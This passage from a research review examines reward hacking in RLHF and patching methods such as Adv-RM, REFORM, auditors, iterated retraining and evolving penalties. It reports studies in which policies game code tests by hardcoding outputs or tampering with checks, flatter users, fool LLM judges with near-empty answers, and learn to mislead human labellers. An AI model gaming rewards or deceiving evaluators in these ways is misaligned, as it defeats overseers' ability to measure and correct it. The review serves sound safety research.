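The policy experiments provide some evidence for safe optimization, but the stopping rule does not. An ordinary policy is a different kind of attacker, and it trained two to three times longer on the patched reward models before problems appeared. I would give this result more weight than the failed attack, though it shows a larger safe budget and doesn't guarantee safety. A better stopping rule would test the reward model with an attacker that had supplied none of the patches, such as one built on a different second reward model, and stop only if that attacker failed.

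### New policies on patched reward models

A separate group, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), later trained policies on reward models patched in this way. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* used Adv-RM as one of several baselines. The group tested policies for sycophancy (dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees), long answers, and gaming code tests by hardcoding outputs or tampering with the checks. They also made a second patched reward model using exploits found by their own attacker, the Hacker. The results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

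| Policy | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Trained on the original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Trained on a reward model patched by Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Trained on one patched with the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Trained on the original plus an auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

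Patching clearly helped. Adv-RM removed about 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 72% of the increase in length, but only 39% of the increase in code gaming. Patching with the Hacker's exploits removed somewhat more of all three increases. Beigi and colleagues think Adv-RM falls short on these habits because both of its reward models inherit the same biases from their training data. This is the gap one would expect from the reward formula.

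They also describe a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. The table doesn't quite show this. It measures the same three habits before and after patching, so the remaining exploitation is what the patches failed to remove. Evidence that policies had found a way around the patches would be new habits appearing, or the old ones returning late in training.

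The last row of the table comes from their own method, which leaves the reward model frozen and patches a separate detector instead. The detector, called the auditor, uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. Among answers that the reward model scored above 0.85, its scores barely distinguished genuine answers (0.91 on average) from exploits (0.89), while the auditor's average probabilities for the two groups were 0.89 and 0.21.

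Policy training multiplies the score by the auditor's probability raised to a power, which was 2 for sycophancy and length. With the average figures, a genuine answer gets a reward of $0.91 \times 0.89^2 = 0.72$, and an exploit gets $0.89 \times 0.21^2 = 0.04$. An imperfect auditor can still be useful, because genuine answers only have to receive higher rewards than exploits.

The auditor trains against the Hacker, which is rewarded for answers that score highly and that the auditor judges genuine. The auditor updates whenever the Hacker is getting past it, and it also trains on older exploits that it still misses. This resembles a patching loop with many small rounds, except that the corrections go into the auditor rather than the reward model. Beigi and colleagues then freeze the auditor and train a new policy. They argue that the freeze is safe because an ordinary policy puts less pressure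 on the auditor than the Hacker did. That seems plausible for sycophancy, which ended close to its original level, but less convincing for code gaming, which was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

Training an auditor on one exploit only partly helped it against others. An auditor trained on length bias alone cut a new policy's sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, close to the 38.4% achieved by an auditor trained on sycophancy. But an auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, whereas one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. Exploits come in families, and a patch can cover much of its own family, but code gaming seems to belong to a different family from length bias and sycophancy.

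### A cheaper search in one round

Adv-RM's main expense is training the attacker. REFORM avoids it by letting the reward model guide the search directly. At each step of a bad answer, Pathmanathan and Huang consider the five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and choose the one that maximizes

$$r(x, y_{<i}, y_i) + \alpha \log \pi^-(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $\pi^-$ is the language model trained on reversed preferences and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. The reward model was trained on complete answers, so its score for half an answer is only a rough guide. Considering ten or more tokens found more high-scoring bad answers but made the text less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept to five.

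The search covered the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are pairs the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Such pairs barely affect further training, but an edited version that reverses the ranking has a large effect. Each selected pair could supply two corrections, one for its good answer and one for its bad one, which presumably explains why the training sets grew by 10% rather than 5%.

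Methods that didn't use the reward model, such as random edits and asking a language model to vary particular attributes, were about as good as methods that did at finding bad answers with high scores. They were much worse at finding good answers with low scores. This second failure gets little attention in work on reward hacking, but it matters because a policy will learn to avoid good answers to which the reward model gives low scores.

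In the conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang report that a single round of patching improved robustness by an average of 35% to 45% across reward models based on Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B. Policies trained on the patched reward models were as good as those trained on the originals, or slightly less harmful.

Pathmanathan and Huang tried to save compute by training the existing reward model on the corrections alone, instead of retraining from scratch on all the data. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely above chance. Adding a penalty meant to keep the model's internal representations close to the original ones raised this only to 52.3%. They did not explore many such penalties, so an update that uses less compute may still be possible. For now, the result suggests that each round of patching requires full retraining.

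### Patched judges and unfamiliar attacks

A language model can also serve as the reward model. It reads a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then outputs yes or no for whether the response is correct. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed a problem with this method when a training run collapsed. Their policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution", which the judge marked as correct. They then tested ten nearly empty responses, including a single colon, on five sets of questions. The judge from the collapsed run, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, accepted them 67% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 15% of the time.

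The researchers made their patch without searching for attacks. They used a language model to write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary judging examples. None of the ten test responses appeared among the fragments. A judge with 7 billion parameters trained on the combined data accepted the ten responses 0.1% of the time, and its agreement with human graders was about the same as without the patch.

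Ordinary training accounts for most of this improvement. A judge trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone accepted the same responses 1.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the model that both judges started from. The patches eliminated most of the remaining acceptances.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested both judges against new attacks. They used six other judges to find short, natural-looking responses that wrongly earned a yes, then tried all of these responses on judges not used in the search. They counted a judge as failing a problem if any of the responses worked.

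| Attack on a competition-maths dataset | Judge without patches | Judge with patches |
|---|---|---|
| Ten responses from Zhao and colleagues | 0.55% | 0.00% |
| New responses found on other judges | 10.8% | 9.6% |

The patches eliminated the old failures but barely reduced the new ones. On school maths, the new responses fooled the unpatched judge on 9.2% of problems and the patched one on 8.9%. A test using only familiar attacks would have missed this remaining weakness. The patched judge still has some use, however. The new responses replaced the policy's entire answer, and when Li and colleagues instead appended them to a wrong solution, the responses fooled neither judge.

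Li and colleagues also patched several judges, and their results for Omni-Judge show how much the choice of negatives matters. They trained Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama, on responses found by attacking Llama-based judges. They then tested it on those responses and on others found by attacking judges from unrelated model families.

| Negatives used as patches | Fooled by its own family's responses | Fooled by other families' responses |
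|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| 265, sampled as they came | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| 265, balanced across nine types | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| 10, covering all nine types | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 50, mostly of two types | 0.7% | 99.9% |

Every recipe worked by the measure in the first column. In the second column, sampling the negatives as they came gave no protection against responses from other families, and the unbalanced set of 50 made the judge far worse than it was with no patches. The last row comes from one training run, and the same recipe did no harm to a judge based on Qwen, so that result deserves some caution. The 265 balanced negatives did much better than the 50 unbalanced ones, so the number of negatives was not itself the problem. A developer who tested only on the kinds of exploit already in the training data could not have told the best of these judges from the worst.

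They then repeated the search against the patched judges. None of 807 candidate responses fooled a 30-billion-parameter judge that had been almost completely vulnerable before patching. None of 50 fooled Omni-Judge either, but this is weaker evidence because searching Omni-Judge directly had found very little even before patching. A new batch of 3,954 responses found on two other models fooled the balanced version of Omni-Judge 12.3% of the time, close to the earlier 10%.

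Finally, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with rewards from the 30-billion-parameter judge, doing ten runs with the unpatched judge and ten with the patched one. On competition maths, the policy collapsed into producing many wrongly rewarded answers in five of the unpatched runs and none of the patched runs. The average number of such answers per run, out of 8,000, was 655 with the unpatched judge and 42 with the patched one.

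Most of the wrongly rewarded answers in the unpatched runs were completely empty, an exploit that the policies found themselves and the search had not supplied. Patching reduced these from 11,594 to 74 across the competition and school maths runs, so the judge had evidently learned something more general from the negatives than a list of strings. This is encouraging evidence for robustness, but a policy this small is a weak attacker, and Li and colleagues leave repeated rounds of patching outside the scope of their work.

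Among the experiments below, only Adv-RM patched a learned reward model, attacked it again and patched it a second time.

| Work | Attacker | Rounds | Retested by a fresh attacker? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues, Adv-RM | Language model trained to split two reward models | 2 | Yes, a retrained attacker of the same kind, plus ordinary policies | Attack stops working; policies improve for two to three times as many steps |
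| Pathmanathan and Huang, REFORM | Token-by-token search guided by the reward model | 1 | Ordinary policies only; robustness measured on fixed edits | 35% to 45% more robust on average |
| Beigi and colleagues, retrained reward model | Hacker policy | 1 | Ordinary policies | Exploitation falls but stays well above its original level |
| Beigi and colleagues, auditor | Hacker policy | Continuous contest; reward model frozen | Ordinary policies | Sycophancy nearly back to its original level; code gaming still raised |
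| Zhao and colleagues | None; shortened solutions | 1 | Yes, by Li and colleagues, with responses found on other judges | Old exploits gone; new ones work almost as well as before |
| Li and colleagues | Search over a judge's own likely outputs | 1 | Yes, the same search repeated, plus small policies | Strong protection with balanced negatives; one unbalanced set made a judge worse |

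## Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs

Iterated RLHF is the version of the patching loop without a dedicated attacker. Its patches come from the policy's latest answers. Each round, called a refresh, consists of labelling those answers and retraining the reward model on them. Wolf and colleagues note that industry has widely adopted the method.

### Which errors a refresh corrects

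The first reward model in a project learns from the starting model's answers, few of which are very good. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, this is why the reward model's scores can stop matching human preferences among high-scoring answers. Policy training then moves the answers further from the ones the reward model has seen. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found that unfamiliar prompts lower a reward model's accuracy and unfamiliar answers lower it more. This is a problem for RLHF because the answers change during training even if the prompts stay the same.

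Labelling more of the starting model's answers would not fix this. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) points out that a finite sample from one policy is unlikely to give accurate estimates for every possible answer. Retraining on the policy's latest outputs has the same limit, but the new comparisons cover the kinds of answers the policy now gives.

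In the toy case with five answers, the reward model overrates invented sources, which the starting model writes once in a million answers. If the developers label 2,000 of the starting model's answers, the chance of seeing an invented source is about 1 in 500. A policy trained with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ invents sources in roughly 7 or 8 of every 10,000 answers, so a sample of the same size would contain one or two. With $\beta = 0.1$, almost every answer in the sample would have one. The developers therefore see the error at about the time it starts to do damage. Before then, retraining corrects it only if a correction to a similar answer happens to cover it.

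A sample full of exploits is also a problem, because comparing two answers that use the same exploit does little to correct it. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers use an exploit and the developers pair answers at random, a share $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs compare an answer that uses the exploit with one that doesn't. This is 50% when half the answers use the exploit, about 2% when 1% or 99% do, and zero when all of them do. So a refresh teaches the reward model most when the policy uses the exploit only some of the time. One way around this is to draw the two answers from different policies, which the procedure in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) allows.

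### From Atari games to chat models

The case for refreshing the reward model predates chat models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games, using a reward model learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they instead collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys.

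Ibarz and colleagues found the same pattern in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), where reward hacking persisted only when they froze the feedback. They concluded that ongoing human feedback prevents reward hacking in Atari games. That result may not extend to free text, which leaves far more room for exploits than a joystick and a button do.

Bai and colleagues applied the idea to a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their refreshed data contained many more high-scoring answers than the original data, which should help a reward model tell good answers from very good ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on the static data. But the assistant's Elo scores, computed from the crowdworkers' pairwise choices, did not match the reward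 models' predictions, so some gap between score and quality remained even with fresh data.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected new comparisons every week and found that reward model accuracy was still rising as the data accumulated. *RLHF Workflow* counts both projects as examples of online iterative RLHF, and notes that outsiders don't have full access to their data, models and training details. Both are good evidence that refreshing the reward model helps produce a better assistant, but they don't show how much exploitation each refresh removed.

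### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues measured this directly in a small simulation using AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided both the labels and the gold reward.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these comparisons, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$). They varied three choices and ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one that had four.

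| Choice | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all of them | All of them |
| Reward used to train the policy | Latest reward model; average or minimum of all reward models; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; the average and minimum gained most from the larger size |
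| Starting point of the policy | Original model; last round's policy; a blend | Original model |

With the best settings, the reward model's average score moved closer to the gold reward in every round. The clearest benefit came under heavy optimization. In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward at that KL divergence, regardless of which comparisons the reward model had trained on. This is a severe test of its kind, since by the best-of-n formula, reaching a KL divergence of 200 would take about $e^{201}$ draws.

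The improvement slowed, though. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every setting. Of the three outcomes Wolf and colleagues had considered (a real fix, a delay or an endless cycle), this looks most like a partial fix, because the damage shrank while the policy's training budget stayed the same each round. But they tracked only scores and did not describe the exploits, so we can't tell whether the remaining ones were new or left over from the first round.

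Keeping every past comparison gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, partly because old comparisons preserve earlier corrections. It also requires more training, since the four reward models use 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, or 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 if each uses only the latest round.

The gains could have come from fresher data or just from more of it, since Gao and colleagues had already shown that more comparisons reduce overoptimization. The runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more data in round four than in round one, yet they avoided the collapse at high KL divergence. Freshness must therefore account for some of the benefit. Measuring how much would also require a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, which Wolf and colleagues did not include.

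### Why overoptimized policies stay broken

Retraining repairs the reward model, but the policy may already have learned bad behavior from the old one. Wolf and colleagues found that the safest approach was to discard the policy after each round and train again from the original model. When they continued from the last policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with a newly trained reward model each time.

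They attribute this to long optimization having removed the variety from the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring answers in a sample more likely. If the sampled answers are all nearly the same, there is no better one to reinforce, however accurate the reward model is. The lack of variety also makes the next refresh less useful, because nearly identical answers make uninformative pairs.

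They also tried a compromise, in which each round starts from a blend of the previous round's starting weights and its trained weights. This improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover. Restarting has drawbacks too, since it discards the good part of what the policy has learned and limits how far it can improve. The practical lesson for developers is to keep a clean copy of the policy from before any heavy optimization.

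### Why the mismatch returns at high KL divergence

A reward model can be right on average but wrong about its highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on the policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores. They rescaled both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. This statistic doesn't compare scores answer by answer, so it would still be zero if a reward model gave the right set of scores to the wrong answers.

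In every round, the mismatch rose again at high KL divergence, after the policy had passed through the region where its answers resembled the training data. This happens because the labels lag behind the policy. The reward model for round three, for example, is trained on the round-two policy's answers. The new policy starts from the original model, and as it trains, its answers become more like the labelled ones, where the reward model is most reliable. But nothing makes the policy stop there, and with more training it produces answers unlike any that were labelled, so the reward model has to extrapolate again.

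The rise was fastest in the first round, so the later reward models extrapolated better. Still, each refresh covers the region the last policy reached, and the next policy can leave it in a new direction. Wolf and colleagues add that steady convergence is not guaranteed, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy.

### Updating the reward while the policy trains

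If the reward model fails because the policy's outputs have shifted away from the labelled examples, developers could retrain it more often. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every step of policy training, using maths problems with known answers. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input.

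The labels come from a rule-based checker that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions. Cooper therefore uses the checker mainly to identify correct solutions. At each step, Cooper picks one of the policy's accepted solutions and has a language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer. Once the checker rejects the rewritten version, the two solutions form a training pair.

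| Reward used to train the policy | Qwen policy, MATH500 accuracy | Llama policy, average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.63% | 38.50% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70% | 24.80% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.55% | 42.19% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.05% | 42.69% |

Both policies got much worse when trained on the frozen reward model. With the Qwen policy, the frozen model's rewards jumped to nearly the maximum of 1 as the policy's accuracy fell, a clear sign of exploitation, while the updated model's rewards stayed around 0.5. The updated model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout training, compared with 89.4% for the frozen model, so benchmark accuracy gave almost no indication that only the frozen model could be exploited.

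Cooper is strong evidence that constantly updating the reward model can prevent a collapse, but the checker alone did almost as well, so most of the updated model's robustness may come from the checker. The policy's own exploits also never enter the data as negatives, because every negative is a rewritten correct solution. If the checker accepts none of the policy's solutions to a problem, Cooper has no pair and skips the update. The method therefore works as long as the policy keeps producing some correct answers, but it couldn't update the reward model if the policy had fully collapsed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't carry over to tasks without clear standards of correctness.

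For open-ended questions, a language model can grade answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) extends the rubric during training. At each step, a language model compares the current policy's eight answers to a prompt with eight from an earlier policy, and turns the differences into about eight new criteria for that prompt. The new criteria could catch habits nobody foresaw, such as praising an answer's relevance within the answer itself to get a higher grade.

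They justify it with a bound. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric, and let $w_I$ be the weights of the missing ones. Then the policy update $g_R$ computed from the rubric differs from the ideal update $g_U$ by at most

$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1.$$

Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the bound. But the proof uses the grader's verdicts on both sides, so it does not cover answers that fool the grader.

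On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, the new criteria raised the win rate from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0%. After a correction for answer length, the win rate rose by only 2.4 points, from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the improvement. Rezaei and colleagues report better benchmark results but do not report a lower rate of exploitation, so their work is only indirect evidence for robustness.

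### Penalties added as exploits appear

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of how a policy behaves under continual patching. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy on clinical counselling and story writing, using reward models fitted to human preferences. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model frozen and subtracts 0.5 points for each listed bad habit that a judge finds in an answer. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers and may add one habit to the list. Habits that no longer appear drop off the list.

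Training on the reward model alone led to the usual rise in scores and fall in quality. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. On an external benchmark that rates counselling conversations from 1 to 6, the policy peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 without penalties, and peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80 with them. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged this benchmark, but scores from two other judges also fell without the penalties and ended higher with them.

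The timing of new penalties is a rough test of whether exploits run out. In counselling, Dynalize added 11 penalties in the first 100 steps and 9 in the second 100, the last at step 187. In story writing, it added 11 and then 4. Discovery therefore slowed clearly in story writing but hardly at all in counselling. The counselling count may overstate the variety of exploits, as at least five of the 20 penalties are for some form of unrequested explanation. Either the list contains near-duplicates, or the policy moved to a close variant each time a penalty blocked the last one. The later exploits were often rare and disappeared within a few steps, which is more encouraging than the count alone.

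Retraining that corrects a policy's visible habits can still miss subtle ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an adapting evaluator might settle into "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". This would look like convergence because the evaluator would stop finding anything to correct.

### Larger models and human preferences

Wolf and colleagues worked with small models because they needed many runs, and even at this size one four-round run took about 35 hours on a single GPU. They cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that the policy's size does not change the shape of the overoptimization curve. But the 160-million-parameter reward models consistently did better than the 70-million ones, so the plateau after three rounds might come later or at a higher level with the much larger reward models that developers use. On the other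 hand, a larger policy might find exploits that a 410-million-parameter one could not.

The simulated labeller is a bigger concern. Coste and colleagues explain that experimenters choose a gold model much larger than the reward model to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to capture. But the gold model is also a finite network, and it applies the same standard to every answer, whereas people disagree with each other, get tired and overlook mistakes. If the policy finds an answer that the gold model wrongly scores highly, the experiment counts it as an improvement. The narrowing gap in the simulation therefore probably overstates what refreshing achieves with human labellers.

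In an experiment closer to real conditions, Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new training pairs from the policy's own answers. Each pair contained a high-scoring answer with none of the counselling habits Dynalize had found and an answer to the same prompt with at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original model.

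A new policy also exploited the new reward model. Benchmark quality rose and then fell while the score kept climbing, and Dynalize found mostly different habits this time. Some difference is expected between any two runs, but when Baldo and colleagues kept the old reward model and changed the training set-up to multi-turn conversations, many of the same habits returned, including stacked questions and menus of options. The retraining therefore probably did suppress the habits it targeted, and the policy developed others. This is the clearest case of displacement in a reward model trained on human preferences.

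The way Baldo and colleagues built the pairs may have contributed, because the preferred answer had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. If that model overvalued some habit not yet on the list, such as a reassuring tone, the preferred answers would tend to have more of it, and training on them would strengthen the bias. Fresh judgments from psychologists would avoid this. The experiment also covers only one round in one task, and they don't report whether the second decline in quality was smaller than the first. In the simulation, the damage shrank over several rounds, so a single retraining can't rule out the same trend here. To settle this, researchers would have to repeat the retraining several times with new human labels and measure how much quality each new policy loses.

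## Failures the labeller does not notice

New human labels can only correct exploits that people recognise. Even a careful labeller will miss some invented sources and some bugs that appear only on rare inputs, and the patching loop then treats those answers as good.

### Convergence to the labeller's judgment

Training has access only to labels, not to true quality, so each patch moves the reward model toward the labeller's judgment, including the labeller's mistakes. When the attacker finds an exploit and the labeller approves it, nobody writes a patch and the exploit keeps its high score. The loop ends once the labeller approves every high-scoring answer the attacker can find. By then, most of the exploits the attacker can still find are ones this labeller tends to miss, and a policy trained on the reward model can still learn them.

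In iterated RLHF, labels can even raise a missed exploit's score, because the labeller has to rank every pair. Suppose labellers choose the exploit over an honest answer with probability $q$. Over many such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the exploit's score leads by

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If labellers notice the flaw 20% of the time and otherwise prefer the exploit because it looks more polished, $q$ is 0.8 and the exploit leads by 1.39 points. More labels make the reward model reproduce this mistake more reliably. If labellers who miss the flaw instead pick at random, $q$ is 0.4, and with enough labels the random choices average out and the honest answer leads by 0.41 points.

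*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a related result for labellers who see only part of what a policy did. If the policy that looks best to them is not actually the best, it must make them overestimate its work more than the best policy would, sacrifice quality to make its good work more visible, or both.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has 90 obvious failures, which the labeller notices 95% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which the labeller notices 20% of the time. The labeller sees every remaining failure once per round, and a patch removes each one noticed. The expected numbers are as follows.

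| Round | Obvious left | Subtle left | Total left | Subtle share | Noticed this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 64% | 87.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 97% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 99.8% | 1.5 |

The total falls because both kinds of failure become rarer. The mix worsens, even though no individual failure becomes subtler, because 80% of the subtle failures survive each round and only 5% of the obvious ones do. This multiplies the ratio of subtle to obvious failures by 16 each round.

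Five failures remain, and the next round will probably find only one of them. Developers would see only the last column, where discoveries fall by 98% between the first round and the third, so they might reasonably think the loop had almost finished. Five failures are much better than a hundred for a user who runs into them by chance, but a heavily optimized policy may need only one to exploit the reward model.

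The expected number of failures still approaches zero if the labeller has some chance of noticing each failure and retraining creates no new ones. After three rounds, there is a 99% chance that no obvious failure is left, but it takes 21 rounds to reach a 90% chance that no subtle one is left. If retraining adds one failure of each kind per round, the expected number settles at about one obvious failure and five subtle ones.

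The total also stays above zero if the labeller can never notice some failures. Suppose five of the subtle failures are undetectable and the labeller notices each of the other five 40% of the time. The average detection rate is still 20% and the first round still ends with 12.5 failures, but the total never drops below five. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) also models automated checkers with a miss rate that varies from error to error. It concludes that researchers must measure miss rates on the model's own errors, because a checker can be excellent at catching other errors and still miss these.

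Real labellers may notice less than the example assumes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of them. The experts caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. They also rarely acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI output was wrong and 17% where it was right. A patch requires the labeller to notice an error and act on it.

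### Good answers labelled as exploits

A labeller can also mistake a good answer for an exploit. The resulting patch teaches the reward model to reject good answers and changes its scores as much as a patch against a real exploit would.

These mistakes make up a larger share of the patches as the policy improves. Suppose the labeller wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, which is half the false-alarm rate in *EduPanel*. Early on, 1,000 high-scoring answers might include 500 obvious exploits. The labeller catches 475 of these and rejects 25 good answers, so 25 of the 500 patches (5%) are wrong. Later, 1,000 high-scoring answers might include only 20 exploits, all subtle. The labeller catches 4 and rejects 49 good answers, so 49 of the 53 patches (92%) are wrong, even though the labeller's accuracy has not fallen on any kind of answer.

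Studies of automated checkers provide some evidence of this shift. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, and that checkers catch fewer of their mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that in these experiments the share of wrong solutions that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the solver got stronger. Checkers also rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. However, they accepted nearly all correct solutions from the strongest solvers, so the rate of wrong rejections may fall as a policy improves. In the example above, more than half of the later patches would still be wrong even if that rate fell to 0.5%.

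A wrong rejection usually does less damage than a wrong acceptance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that randomly flipped unit-test results during training. The policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found the same ordering with the total amount of error held constant. But wrong rejections still do damage. In *TinyV* (2025), 38.5% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct, and repairing such errors raised a policy's average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

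Consistent errors do more harm than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained without the error. Policies did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time its trigger appeared. All these experiments trained policies directly on a checker's verdicts. A reward model trained on the labels might smooth out random errors, but it would probably learn consistent ones.

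### Do errors become harder to notice?

The worked example does not depend on the failures themselves changing. Optimization could make matters worse by producing new errors that are harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 people who judged answers about long passages and 10 students who judged programs, with three minutes per answer and ten per program. For the reading task, one policy trained on a reward model fitted to judgments of similar answers, and another trained on a reward model fitted to general chat preferences. The programming policy earned reward for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people check code.

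| Measure, before → after training | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Human judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the errors were. After training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and still did worse.

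In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the finding. They found that the code cut the reading passages so short that about 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw no passage at all. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When they gave the policy and the reward model the full text and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall.

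Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because people with limited time cannot check everything. That fairly describes some labelling, but not RLHF in general. The experiment is best read as a study of labels from someone who cannot check the answer, and we can infer little about ordinary training from the size of its effects. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the reading task with the general reward and did not repeat the human study. They also found shortened prompts in the programming task, but in a smaller share of cases (around 30 to 35%), so the programming result is less clearly undermined.

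A newer experiment with AI labellers found a similar effect. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small language model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without a reference solution and train on those judgments. The model's approval rate for its own answers rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, this inflation disappeared.

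But Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started at 84%, and approval exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points after training. A judge can overrate a policy by at most the share of answers the policy gets wrong, so the danger is greatest on tasks the policy mostly fails.

### Stronger and assisted labellers

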